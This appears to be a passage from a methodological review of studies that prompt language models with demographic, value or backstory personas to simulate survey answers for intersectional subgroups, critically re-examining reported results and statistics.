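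A further experiment copied internal activity from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, to test whether the answers would change with it. Only combinations of race and political ideology showed an effect that remained after statistical correction, and the model's internal map of those combinations was among the less faithful ones. The experiment used a single 7-billion-parameter model and swapped whole identities, so it did not test whether one of two attributes goes missing. The result still makes it more plausible that a discarded attribute is present in the model but underused.

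A small statistical model, trained on real survey data to predict answers from the language model's internal activity, had 22% to 30% less error than the language model's own answers. Robbani found that the average real answer of the other groups to the same question was an even better predictor, though it used no information about the group. For combinations of age and party, the error was 0.133 for this average, 0.211 for the statistical model and 0.300 for the language model's own answers.

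## Does adding demographic attributes bring answers closer to people's?

The Pew personas had at most three attributes. If a model uses only one or two of those, a list of eight shouldn't help much, although it would give the model more facts to pick from. Until recently, researchers mostly compared personas that had either one attribute or a full list against no persona. Beck and colleagues did this with five attributes and seven datasets in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2024). According to a summary in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026), single attributes changed a model's answers and the full list changed them the most. So models react to the extra text, but the changes can make their answers worse.

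In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), Hu and Collier used regressions to test how well people's attributes predict the labels they give to texts. The attributes usually explained less than 10% of the variation, as Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues report in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Even a model that used every attribute perfectly would therefore gain little from them on such tasks.

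### Every combination of attributes on five tasks

Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested the attribute lists of intermediate length that earlier work had left out. They used five datasets in which people had labelled short texts and reported facts about themselves. In four, people rated toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness on a five-point scale. In the fifth, the label was one of seven emotions attached to a described event. The datasets record between five and nine attributes per person, and the researchers tried every combination, which meant 255 combinations for the eight attributes in the toxicity dataset and 511 for the nine in the sentiment dataset.

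Five small models with public weights typically had to predict how a person with the attributes listed in the prompt would rate a text. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The added detail came from real people's records. However, the scores pool all the raters, so they don't show how well a model did for any particular group, whether defined by one trait or several.

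For the four rating tasks, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,E_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}.$$

Here O is the share of cases in which the person chose rating i and the model chose j, E is the share expected if the two were unrelated, and k is the number of options. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a five-point scale, a miss of one step counts one-sixteenth as much as a miss of four. The emotions have no natural order, so that task uses plain accuracy.

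Adding attributes helped most on toxicity. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, and Qwen's rose from 0.157 to 0.294 with age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion. On politeness, attributes usually lowered agreement. Llama's kappa fell from 0.349 to 0.252 when the prompt gave the rater's race, and DeepSeek's fell from 0.244 to 0.101. On the emotion task, the effect varied even more between models. Adding age raised Mistral's accuracy from 48% to 61%, but adding the person's field of study lowered Gemma's from 73% to 42%.

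Scores may have fallen from the no-attribute level partly because the wording changed. The model had to rate the text itself when the prompt gave no attributes, but had to predict someone else's rating when it did. There was no control prompt that asked how "a person" would rate the text, with no further description. On politeness, all five attributes lowered Llama's kappa, by between 0.067 and 0.112, so the drop was not specific to race. DeepSeek's score also fell to between 0.101 and 0.137 whichever attribute the prompt included. The similarity of these drops suggests that some of the decline came from asking the model to imagine another person.

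### Is there a best number of attributes?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and declines with the full set, which they call an over-specification threshold. If this threshold were real, it would be useful for simulating intersectional subgroups, since two or three attributes are enough to define many of them.

The paper's tables give only partial support. In 12 of the 25 pairings of a model with a task, the best score came from the prompt with no attributes. In 11 it came from one to three attributes, and in two from four or more. One of the 11 is doubtful because the paper prints two no-attribute scores for Mistral on offensiveness, 0.243 and 0.284, and the best combination's score of 0.246 beats only the first. The paper also claims that the full set "never helps", but using all eight attributes raised Qwen's toxicity kappa from 0.157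 to 0.240, and using all seven raised Mistral's emotion accuracy from 48% to 60%. On toxicity, only DeepSeek did significantly worse with the full set than with none.

The bigger problem is that the researchers' curves show the best combination for each number of attributes. Eight attributes allow 8 single-attribute prompts, 28 pairs, 56 triples and 70 sets of four, and then the numbers fall again to a single set of all eight. The best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, even if all the combinations are equally good.

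If the scores were independent and varied by chance around the same average, the best of 8 would be about 1.4 standard deviations above that average, the best of 28 about 2.0 and the best of 70 about 2.4. The full set has only one score, so its expected advantage is zero. The curve would therefore rise and fall even if the number of attributes made no difference. Real combinations overlap, which makes their scores more alike and the advantage smaller. Chance alone would also put the peak at four attributes, later than most of the observed peaks, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, a fall from the best pair to the full set is very weak evidence that eight attributes are too many.

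A fairer comparison is between the full set and the average single attribute, since neither involves picking a winner. The paper has no averages for the sizes in between, but it does list every single-attribute score. These are the results averaged over the five models, with kappa for the first four tasks and accuracy for emotion:

| Task (attributes available) | No attributes | Average single attribute | Each model's best single attribute | All attributes |
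|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (8) | 0.208 | 0.199 | 0.240 | 0.214 |
| Sentiment (9) | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.296 |
| Politeness (5) | 0.370 | 0.304 | 0.325 | 0.298 |
| Offensiveness (5) | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.184 | 0.161 |
| Emotion (7) | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.564 | 0.541 |

The full set of eight attributes did better than the average single attribute in 14 of the 25 pairings, worse in 10 and the same in one. It did better for all five models on toxicity and worse for all five on sentiment, and made almost no difference on politeness and offensiveness. These data therefore show neither a general penalty nor a general benefit from long lists. Much of the apparent peak comes from choosing a good attribute after seeing the scores. For Mistral on toxicity, for example, LGBTQ status alone gave 0.316, compared with 0.268 for the average single attribute and 0.271 for all eight together.

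Choosing a good combination in advance is harder. Kamruzzaman and colleagues picked the best-scoring combinations using the same ratings they report as the result, so those combinations would probably score lower on new ratings. A researcher who has no human ratings yet also can't know whether to include LGBTQ status or age.

### Can the human ratings predict which attribute will help?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues used the human data to measure three properties of each attribute, without using a language model. They then tested whether high scores on these properties predicted good agreement when the attribute was the only one in the prompt.

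The simplest property is magnitude, which is how strongly an attribute is related to people's ratings. To measure it, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict ratings from the raters' attributes alone. They then used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, to find how much each attribute contributed. For toxicity, how important religion was to the rater contributed most to the predictions. But magnitude didn't predict which attributes would help a language model. Across the 25 pairings, the rank correlations ranged from −0.595 to +0.571, and none was statistically significant.

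Learnability also takes the text into account. A person's gender might affect how they react to particular words even if men and women give the same average rating. The researchers trained a linear classifier with a separate weight for every combination of a word and a demographic category, so that "threat" could count differently for women and men. An attribute is learnable if this classifier predicts new ratings well. On sentiment, learnability correlated positively with agreement for all five models, but never significantly. On toxicity, the correlation for Qwen was 0.714 and significant. On offensiveness, the correlation was −0.7 or lower for four of the five models. These negative correlations rest on only five attributes, whose learnability scores were all between 0.297 and 0.316, so small changes in the scores could reorder the attributes.

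To explain the reversal, the researchers introduced coherence. They took the 200 words that mattered most for an attribute and compared the weights that the classifier had learned for each pair of categories, such as women and men. If both groups react to the same words in the same way, the correlation is positive. If words that raise one group's ratings lower the other's, it is negative. They averaged these correlations over all pairs of categories, using Fisher's transformation:

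$$\bar\rho=\tanh\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{arctanh}\rho_i\right).$$

They propose that learnable attributes help only when they are coherent. Some of the toxicity results fit this proposal. Race and LGBTQ status had the highest coherence, at 0.250 and 0.208, and appeared in many of the best combinations. Religion is a problem for the theory because it was Gemma's best attribute despite having almost zero coherence.

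The sentiment results are a worse problem for the coherence explanation. Gender had by far the lowest coherence in the study, −0.633, and the researchers use this to explain why gender prompts failed on sentiment. But gender was the best single attribute on that task for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and tied for best for DeepSeek. On emotion, country and field of study were both more coherent than age but generally worked less well, which the researchers acknowledge. They report no correlation between coherence and the models' agreement, although they do report one for each of the other two properties.

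It's also unclear why opposed groups should be a problem. Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that no single persona prompt can satisfy both, but each prompt describes only one rater. A prompt describing a woman only has to reproduce women's reactions. If men and women reacted identically to every text, stating the rater's gender would be useless. Opposed reactions might still matter if models understand an attribute only vaguely and adjust their answers in much the same way whatever its value, but the study doesn't test this.

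For each text, the researchers also recorded which neurons were most active while the model wrote its answer, with and without an attribute in the prompt. On toxicity, roughly 70% to 80% of DeepSeek's most active neurons under a demographic prompt were not among the most active without one, compared with less than half for the other four models. Yet DeepSeek did worse with every attribute. An attribute can therefore greatly change a model's internal activity without making its answers more like people's, as in the Mistral experiment described earlier. Some of the change may again come from asking about another person, because the comparison used the same two wordings.

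### Eight attributes or none on a values survey

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using survey questions rather than toxicity ratings. It used US respondents' answers to 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona came from one respondent's record and included up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The control prompt was identical except that it left out these attributes.

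There were more than 70,000 pairings of a respondent with a question, and Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B each answered once per pairing with each prompt. The researchers counted exact matches with the person behind the persona. For the 22 questions with ordered options, they also gave partial credit:

$$s=1-\frac{|\hat y-y|}{k-1},$$

where y is the person's answer, ŷ is the model's answer and k is the number of options. An answer one step away on a four-option scale scores 0.67.

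Adding the eight attributes made almost no difference overall. Llama's exact-match rate went from 37.0% to 36.6% and Qwen's from 39.1% to 39.8%, compared with 27.3% for random guessing. With partial credit, Llama's score fell from 0.621 to 0.612 and Qwen's stayed at 0.627. None of the differences between the persona and control prompts was statistically significant.

Large effects in opposite directions could average out to near zero, so Taday Morocho and colleagues also compared the prompts question by question. Most scores barely changed, and the largest changes were on a few questions. On confidence in the United Nations, for example, the personas increased exact matches for both models, but only Qwen's partial-credit score also rose. Llama's didn't rise despite the extra exact matches, so its other answers must have been further off on average.

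They also scored 46 subgroups, each defined by one trait, but no combinations such as Black respondents with low incomes. The subgroup table doesn't support the abstract's claim that persona prompting "in many cases, significantly degrades performance". It covers two models and two measures, giving 184 comparisons of persona and control prompts. Only six show a significant difference, even at a lenient 10% level, and two of those are improvements, both for a group of four farm owners. If the personas had no effect, we would expect about 18 significant differences by chance.

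Without a persona, both models matched low-income respondents less often than middle-income ones. Adding the attributes raised exact matches for the low-income group from 34.7% to 36.6% with Llama and from 36.9% to 38.5% with Qwen, and the gap between the two income groups shrank in both models. The gap between respondents with the lowest and highest levels of education also shrank in both, though only 45 people were in the lowest group. None of these gains was significant by itself, but the pattern is worth testing again and is a reason not to assume that attributes always hurt the groups a model matches poorly without a persona.

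The study tested only two small models, with one version of the prompt, and didn't repeat runs to see how much the answers would vary. The result also depends on scoring individual matches, which may be the measure that demographic attributes improve least.

### Why totals can improve when individual matches don't

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would answer yes to a question. The groups are equally large, so half of all respondents say yes. A model with no persona might answer yes every time. It would match 50% of individuals, but its total variation distance (TV) from the population's answers would be 0.50, about the worst possible on this question.

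Now suppose the model is given each person's group and answers yes for a random 60% of A and 40% of B. Its distribution of answers is correct for each group and for the population, but it matches only 52% of individuals (0.6² + 0.4²). Fully correcting the distribution would therefore raise the match rate by just two points, a change that the World Values Survey comparison could easily miss.

Demographics leave much of a person's opinions uncertain, so there will always be a limit to how well a simulation based on them can match an individual's answers. Fröhling and colleagues cite Hwang and colleagues (2023), who found that people with the same basic demographics agreed with each other at a kappa of only about 0.5. A good simulation should reproduce that disagreement.

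An older study, *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (Geng, He and Trotta, 2024), shows how extra attributes can restore variety to simulated answers. It simulated 16,132 respondents to the European Social Survey in Germany, Greece, Bulgaria and Italy. The basic prompt gave a respondent's gender, year of birth and country, so the prompt was identical for all German men born in 1990. GPT-3.5's answers to it varied far less than the real ones. A longer prompt added each person's occupation from the survey record.

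On a statement about gay and lesbian people being free to live as they wish, the variation in GPT-3.5's answers became more realistic once the prompt included occupation. The researchers then measured how much the simulated and real answers overlapped on nine questions in the four countries. Their index divides the answers that the two distributions share by all the answers in either. For one group it is another way of expressing TV:

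$$J=\frac{1-TV}{1+TV}.$$

Adding occupation improved the overlap in 25 of 36 cases and brought the average answer closer in 22. If occupation had no effect, we'd expect about 18 for each. This is weak evidence that occupation improves the averages and only somewhat stronger evidence that it improves the overlap, especially since the same nine questions recur in each country.

Adding occupation to the persona didn't help every model. On a statement about gay and lesbian people, it reduced the gap between GPT-4o's average answer for Germans and the real average from 1.37 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but Llama-3-8B's error grew from 1.19 to 1.48. Geng and colleagues reported these results by country, so we can't tell from them whether occupation helped with any particular intersectional subgroup.

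A newer study more clearly favours longer lists of attributes. In *Evaluating the Statistical Realism of LLM-Generated Social Science Data* (2026), Xie and colleagues gave models demographic facts and simulated answers to held-out survey questions. Fröhling and colleagues report that adding more attributes improved the models' ability to reproduce the real responses. This conflicts with the claimed peak at one to three attributes, but the designs differ. Xie and colleagues tried to recreate populations answering surveys, while Kamruzzaman and colleagues scored matches between individual ratings of texts. Two toxicity ratings agree mostly because of the comment being rated, whereas a survey question is the same for everyone, so all the variation in answers comes from the people.

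Fröhling and colleagues also scored whole distributions of answers in their own experiments, and prompts with five-attribute personas came closer to the human answers than prompts without a persona. But the attributes included opinions and behaviour as well as demographics, so some of the gain may come from information that demographic prompts leave out.

Irrelevant attributes can still make answers worse. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo et al., 2025) tested personas on tasks with objectively correct answers. According to Fröhling and colleagues' summary, details such as a name or favourite colour lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points, while relevant expertise and education mostly had the expected effects. This doesn't contradict the findings of Xie and colleagues, because answering correctly is a different goal from answering as a group would, but it does mean that we can't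 count on a model to ignore irrelevant details.

### Demographics beside a person's own opinion

Demographic attributes often stand in for something more direct, such as what the person already thinks. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how much demographics add once a model has that information. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again on a five-point scale.

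A model tried to predict each participant's final view. The full persona contained the participant's initial view, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality traits, all from the participant's own survey answers. The researchers then removed the demographics, the personality traits or both, and ran three models again. The table gives the average human answer minus the average simulated answer:

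| Persona | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| Without demographics | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Without personality | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Without either | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing demographics made Qwen's average slightly worse and the other two models' averages slightly better. The largest change from the complete persona came from removing personality traits for GPT-5-Mini, and it was less than 0.05 points. Pohl and colleagues conclude that demographics and personality had no consistent effect.

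Their measure is lenient because errors in opposite directions cancel. With the complete persona, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference of the six models in the main experiment, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points, the second largest. Removing demographics could therefore have made individual predictions worse without changing the average difference. The researchers also scored the whole sample together, so they can't say whether demographics helped with any subgroup.

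For this task, though, ignoring demographics may be right. Of the demographic and personality traits Pohl and colleagues analysed, only working part-time instead of full-time had a noticeable relationship with how far the real participants changed their minds. Their initial views mattered much more. Some models nevertheless responded to traits that made no noticeable difference among the participants. GPT-5.2's simulated changes were related to ethnicity and qualifications, and Claude Opus 4.6's to agreeableness.

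Most opinion simulations have to produce a person's initial view rather than start from it. The researchers tested this too, by asking six models to predict people's initial views from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. All six produced distributions that differed significantly from the real one, with too few people holding strong views, so these details were not enough to replace asking people what they thought. The researchers didn't run the test without demographics, so we don't know whether including them improved the predictions.

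## Does it matter which attributes are added?

Demographics added little to personas that already included a person's opinions, so the kind of fact may matter more than the number. Survey records usually hold hundreds of answers besides age, race and party, and a researcher can put any of them into a persona. Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing which ones to include.

### Picking five attributes for each question

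The study used the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey, along with its German counterpart and the US and German parts of the World Values Survey. Each survey had 1,528 to 5,246 respondents and 207 to 582 variables. The researchers held out 20 questions per survey, and most methods chose a new set of five attributes for each question. Six Qwen and Llama models then answered each question once per respondent, using that person's real values for the five attributes.

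Two of the methods were statistical. One chose the five variables most correlated with the held-out question, and the other chose the five most important in a random forest, a standard prediction algorithm. A third method chose the questions worded most like the held-out one, and a fourth always used the five variables on which people differed most. The remaining two prompted the language model, one to name the best five variables and the other to score every variable from 0 to 100.

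All six methods of choosing attributes brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one than using no persona did. Simple correlation did best, and both statistical methods beat asking the model to choose. The paper charts the gains without stating their size, but the ranking held across surveys and model families. The models' choices also varied between runs. When asked repeatedly to name the best five attributes, the smallest models gave their most frequent choice in only about 15% of runs, compared with 57% for Llama-3.3-70B.

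This seems to contradict Kamruzzaman and colleagues, who found that how strongly an attribute was related to people's ratings didn't predict whether adding it would help. But they had only a few facts to choose from, nearly all demographic. A method that can search hundreds of attitudes and habits will usually find one much more closely related to the question.

### Do personas work better where people disagree?

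Fröhling and colleagues suspected that personas help most on divisive questions. For questions with unordered options they measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that an even split scores 1. For ordered options they used a measure called dissention:

$$D=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log_2\left(1-\frac{|k-\mu|}{K-1}\right),$$

where p is the share choosing option k, μ is the average answer and K is the number of options. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly between the two ends of the scale.

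Models with personas did better on the most divisive questions than on the least divisive ones, while models without personas showed the opposite pattern. The researchers conclude that relevant attributes help a model reproduce real differences between people, but add noise where nearly everyone agrees.

There is a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. Suppose a model with no persona always gives the majority answer. Its TV will be 0.50 on a question that splits 50 to 50, but only 0.05 on one that splits 95 to 5. If irrelevant attributes made it answer at random, the TV would be 0 on the divisive question and 0.45 on the other. So any attributes that scatter the answers would help on divisive questions and hurt elsewhere. (The study used a different distance, but the same logic applies.)

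The researchers acknowledge that they did not test randomly chosen attributes for comparison. They also scored only whole populations, so swapping personas between respondents would not have changed any score. Correlated attributes did better, which is some evidence that content matters, but they may also scatter the answers more. The study compared only the most and least divisive questions, so it doesn't show how much of the variation in performance is explained by disagreement.

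### Stated values or demographic facts

A researcher could describe a person's values instead of demographic facts. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues did this in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), using World Values Survey respondents from ten places, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and the UK. They took each person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places societies between traditional and secular values and between an emphasis on survival and on self-expression. A language model turned each answer into a short description, and other models answered held-out questions as the person described.

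The score was the error in each country's average answer. In the ablation experiments, which changed one part of the method at a time, value descriptions consistently had a lower error than demographic descriptions. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only slightly, which suggests that the values already conveyed most of what the model would have inferred from the country. In the main results, the largest improvements over other prompts were for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana.

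Stating a person's values could help with intersectional subgroups. The models in the Pew study under-used the labels "Black" and "Hispanic", and a statement of values doesn't depend on the model responding to a label. But Abels and colleagues measured accuracy only for whole countries, where errors about different groups can cancel out.

The personas also left the answers much less varied than real ones. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, but this tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues added a correction:

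$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}.$$

Here p is the model's probability for option k, r is the option's position on the scale, T is the temperature, and β is the number that restores the original average. They set T using other questions that had human answers, and the resulting spread was much closer to the spread of the human answers.

### Departures from one's own party

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, examined how models use party, the attribute political scientists use most. Their basic persona gave a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Across three US surveys and three models, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. This is called over-determination, meaning that the persona predicts the simulated answer far better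 than the same facts predict a real person's. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's opinions.

Their remedy adds three kinds of statement: how closely the person follows politics, how important six values such as tradition and security are to them, and how their views on each issue differ from those of most people with the same politics. A strong Democrat might be described as "somewhat more conservative" on climate policy and "noticeably more liberal" on regulating banks. Personas who follow politics closely have no such differences, while those who rarely follow it differ on about 80% of issues.

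The researchers drew the added details at random from fixed distributions rather than from the real respondents, so the details can make a simulated public more realistic without making any individual prediction more accurate. They also made each persona's answers more consistent, a step they call sharpening, and adjusted the totals to match the real results within each party.

They scored how far the correlations between answers were from the real ones. Random answering can improve this score, because noise weakens correlations that are too strong. So they also measured reliability, or how consistently a persona would answer the same question twice:

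$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance between personas}}{\text{variance between personas}+\text{variance within a persona}}.$$

These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B on a survey that asked most of its respondents the same questions again ten days later. Reliability is relative to that of the real respondents:

| Persona | Correlation error | Reliability | Error after sharpening | Reliability after sharpening |
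|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Facts in first-person sentences | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| Model-written life story plus facts | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Latent-predisposition persona | – | – | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| Another sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 | – | – |

The backstory seems to do slightly better only when its personas don't have to answer consistently. Bang and colleagues compared all methods at 90% of human reliability, on two models and three surveys. Their personas had the lowest error in all six model-survey combinations, 10% to 32% below the best alternative that could reach that reliability, though in one combination the lead was too small to be confident about.

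The improvement depended on what the new statements said, not just on the extra text. Replacing them with hobbies and routines raised the error in the table from 1.68 to 2.10. Removing only the departures from the party line raised it to 1.85, and removing only the values raised it to 1.78. On Google's Gemma model, however, removing the values lowered the error from 1.84 to 1.74.

The comparison is less informative about life stories in general, because the researchers asked for stories of about 120 words that avoided political issues, while their own personas addressed every issue in the survey. They also tested Anthology, which matches respondents to ready-made life stories, but with assistant models instead of the base models it was designed for. On OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which they couldn't sharpen, their personas did worse than an alternative after calibration to each party's results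 (2.22 compared with 1.91).

The method is also limited for subgroups such as Black Republicans, because the random departures don't depend on race. Black and white Republicans get the same mixture of departures, which adds variety within each group but no average difference between the groups. Any real difference would have to come from the word "Black" in the prompt, which models tend to under-use.

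### Supplying a person's past answers

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write personas from real people's behaviour, then simulated each group with 30 of them. Personas based on film reviews did not help. Their TV on GSS questions was 0.169, the same as with no information about the group, while prompts that stated only the group's defining trait had a TV of 0.151.

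Past answers from the same survey were more promising. The researchers used 20% to 80% of the GSS questions to write the personas and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with three random splits of the questions, and the average TVs were:

| Share of questions used | Past answers only | Past answers and true demographics | Defining trait only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
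| 40% | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.159 |
| 60% | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| 80% | 0.163 | 0.134 | 0.149 |

Lee and colleagues write that personas with true demographics consistently beat the single trait from 40% onwards. But the lead at 40% and 60% was only 0.002, and the personas did slightly worse in one of the three splits at each level. They did better in all three splits only at 80%, by 0.015 on average. Respondents had answered about 36 of the 60 questions, so 80% is roughly 29 past answers per person. The test questions also changed with the share used, and the single-trait prompts, which use no past answers, improved at 80% too. The gap between the last two columns is therefore a better guide than the fall from 0.160 to 0.134.

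At every level, personas with past answers but no true demographics did worse than personas with a single trait. The model had to infer each person's demographics to assign the persona to a group, and it was often wrong.

The study defined each group by a single trait. The gain at 80% was largest for the smallest groups, which is encouraging for intersectional subgroups, but the researchers note that leaving out intersections may understate how hard it is to simulate more narrowly defined groups.

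### Does an attribute's effect keep its direction?

An attribute that moves answers the right way in a short persona could move them the wrong way in a longer one. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this against real intersectional groups. They used four attributes with two values each (gender, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status) in 14 countries. To measure an attribute's effect, they changed only that attribute, then compared the shift in the model's answers with the difference between matching groups of survey respondents.

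They sorted the results by whether the model's effect had the wrong direction ("flipped"), was too large ("stereotyping"), was too small ("erasure") or was about right ("aligned"). They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce both the survey's shifts and each group's most common answer. This raised the share of aligned effects for the United States at every tolerance they tried.

However, an attribute's effect can correctly change direction when other attributes are added. Rural residents might support a policy less than urban residents overall only because fewer of them have degrees. Among graduates, the difference could disappear or reverse, so the right comparison is with people who share all the other attributes, as in this study. The main results don't compare each attribute's direction in one-attribute and four-attribute personas, so they don't show how often a longer persona reverses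 it.

They do show overall accuracy at each length, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Attributes besides country | Untrained model | Trained with ACE-Align |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.25 | 85.87 |
| 2 | 81.29 | 85.80 |
| 3 | 80.99 | 85.65 |
| 4 | 80.60 | 85.42 |

The groups being scored get smaller and noisier as attributes are added, so the small decline doesn't mean that extra attributes made the answers worse. Prompting the model to reason like an anthropologist raised the scores by only 0.16 to 0.39 points in the one- and four-attribute cases, so most of the improvement required training.

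The training also requires survey data for the intersectional subgroups. Luo and colleagues accepted a comparison if both groups had at least ten respondents. If the true shares answering yes were 55% and 45%, samples of ten from each group would show the difference in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Some effects that look flipped may therefore reflect errors in the survey estimates rather than in the model.

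### Do the best attributes give away the answer?

The most helpful attributes are often very close to the question. One of Lee and colleagues' example personas supports more spending on education and healthcare, opposes the death penalty and doesn't consider premarital sex wrong. A model that predicts this person's view on another social issue may do little more than repeat an opinion it has already read. In the German survey that Fröhling and colleagues used, three held-out questions were about how important particular reasons for leaving the church had been to people who had left. The researchers excluded the held-out questions from the personas, but answers about other reasons appear to have remained available. They didn't examine which attributes each method picked.

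This could also explain the jump at 80% in the GSS experiment. If only one other survey question is closely related to a held-out question, the chance that the persona includes the related question rises from 20% to 80% as the researchers supply more answers. Bang and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their stated departures didn't carry over to issues the persona left out.

Other results are harder to explain as repetition. Choosing the questions with the most similar wording did worse than choosing them by correlation, but it should have done at least as well if only near-copies of the question mattered. Abels and colleagues also found that error was substantially higher when they gave models the raw survey answers instead of descriptions based on them, even though the underlying information was the same.

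Using a related answer is legitimate if the goal is to predict a new question, but a regression can use the same answers, so a language model may not be needed. In *German General Social Survey Personas* (2026), models with personas were competitive with a random forest in most settings. Fröhling and colleagues cite this result but didn't repeat the comparison with their own attributes. Bang and colleagues applied their random departures directly to the demographic persona's answer probabilities instead of putting them in the prompt. At human-level reliability, this achieved most of the improvement on Qwen but almost none on Gemma, so the need for a language model may depend on which one is used.

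Party, by contrast, is far from enough to predict a real person's answer, but models often respond as though it were, at least on political issues. Adding party can therefore improve the contrast between Democrats and Republicans while making Black Republicans too similar to other Republicans.

### Choosing attributes for thirty people

Choosing attributes by how strongly they correlate with answers to a question works when thousands of people have answered it. With only thirty Black Republicans, this method would mostly select attributes that correlate with their answers by chance. Even if none of 200 candidate attributes were really related to their answers, the strongest correlation in a sample that small would be about 0.5. Using the whole survey to choose attributes is safer, but it assumes that what predicts opinion in general also predicts it within the subgroup.

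The researcher then needs to know how those attributes are distributed among Black Republicans. Drawing values from all Republicans would lose some of what makes the group distinctive, and drawing them from the thirty real members would carry over their sampling error. Abels and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after relatively few personas, so researchers can make fewer model calls, but it remains uncertain whether the people behind the personas are typical of the group.

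Values may have a practical advantage, because surveys often repeat questions about religion, trust and basic values. A researcher could pool responses from Black Republicans across several waves to estimate their values, then use those values to simulate answers to a newer question. None of these studies tested this approach, and opinions within the group may have changed between waves. Pooling would still be a better use of scarce data than looking for thirty people who had answered nearly the same question.

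## Do life-story backstories match subgroups better than lists of attributes?

A researcher who can't tell which attributes matter for thirty Black Republicans could give the model life stories instead. Each story includes details about family, work and beliefs, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this idea. Three later papers from overlapping teams at the University of California, Berkeley, extend it.

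### How Anthology works

The method, called Anthology, starts with life stories written by a language model. Moon and colleagues gave davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, an interview question about age, upbringing and interests, and had it continue the text as the person answering. They chose a base model because assistant models produced short, evasive stories. In one of the roughly 10,000 stories, a narrator in their sixties remembers growing up in the backwoods, going to school hungry and having a mother who spent the narrator's allowance on roses.

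A story like this may never mention race or income, so the second step is a demographic survey of the narrators. GPT-4o looks for explicit statements of age, income and education. For any of these that the story doesn't state, and for all other traits, Llama 3 reads the story and answers a demographic question 40 times as the narrator. If 30 of the 40 answers are "female", the narrator gets a 0.75 probability of being female.

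The third step matches stories to the respondents of a real survey. For a respondent h and a story s, the score is

$$w(h,s)=\prod_{l=1}^{k}P_s(t_l),$$

where t_l is the respondent's value for the l-th trait and P_s(t_l) is the probability that the narrator shares it. If the respondent is a woman over 65, a story that is 0.75 likely to have a female narrator and 0.6 likely to have one over 65 scores 0.45. Greedy matching gives each respondent the story with the highest score, so several respondents can share a story. Maximum-weight matching uses each story at most once and makes the total score as high as possible.

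Finally, Anthology gives the model the story, followed by the matched respondent's own attributes. The model then answers the survey questions in order, with its earlier answers kept in context. Anthology therefore uses the story in addition to the list of attributes.

### Why a story might carry more than a list

A list that gives someone's age, income and education leaves everything else about them open. The model has to answer for an average of all the people who fit, or choose one kind of person without showing that it has done so. A story fills in many of these gaps. The hungry childhood in the backwoods suggests something about region, schooling and perhaps religion, and the narrator's vocabulary suggests more. Because the model writes these details together, they will tend to be ones that occur together in text by real people. Drawing each attribute separately from population statistics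 loses those connections.

Backstories should also help capture the variation within a subgroup, since two women of the same age and income can have very different stories. But a model can still invent an unrealistic mix of details, and matching corrects the mix only for traits the researchers measured.

### The comparison on Pew surveys

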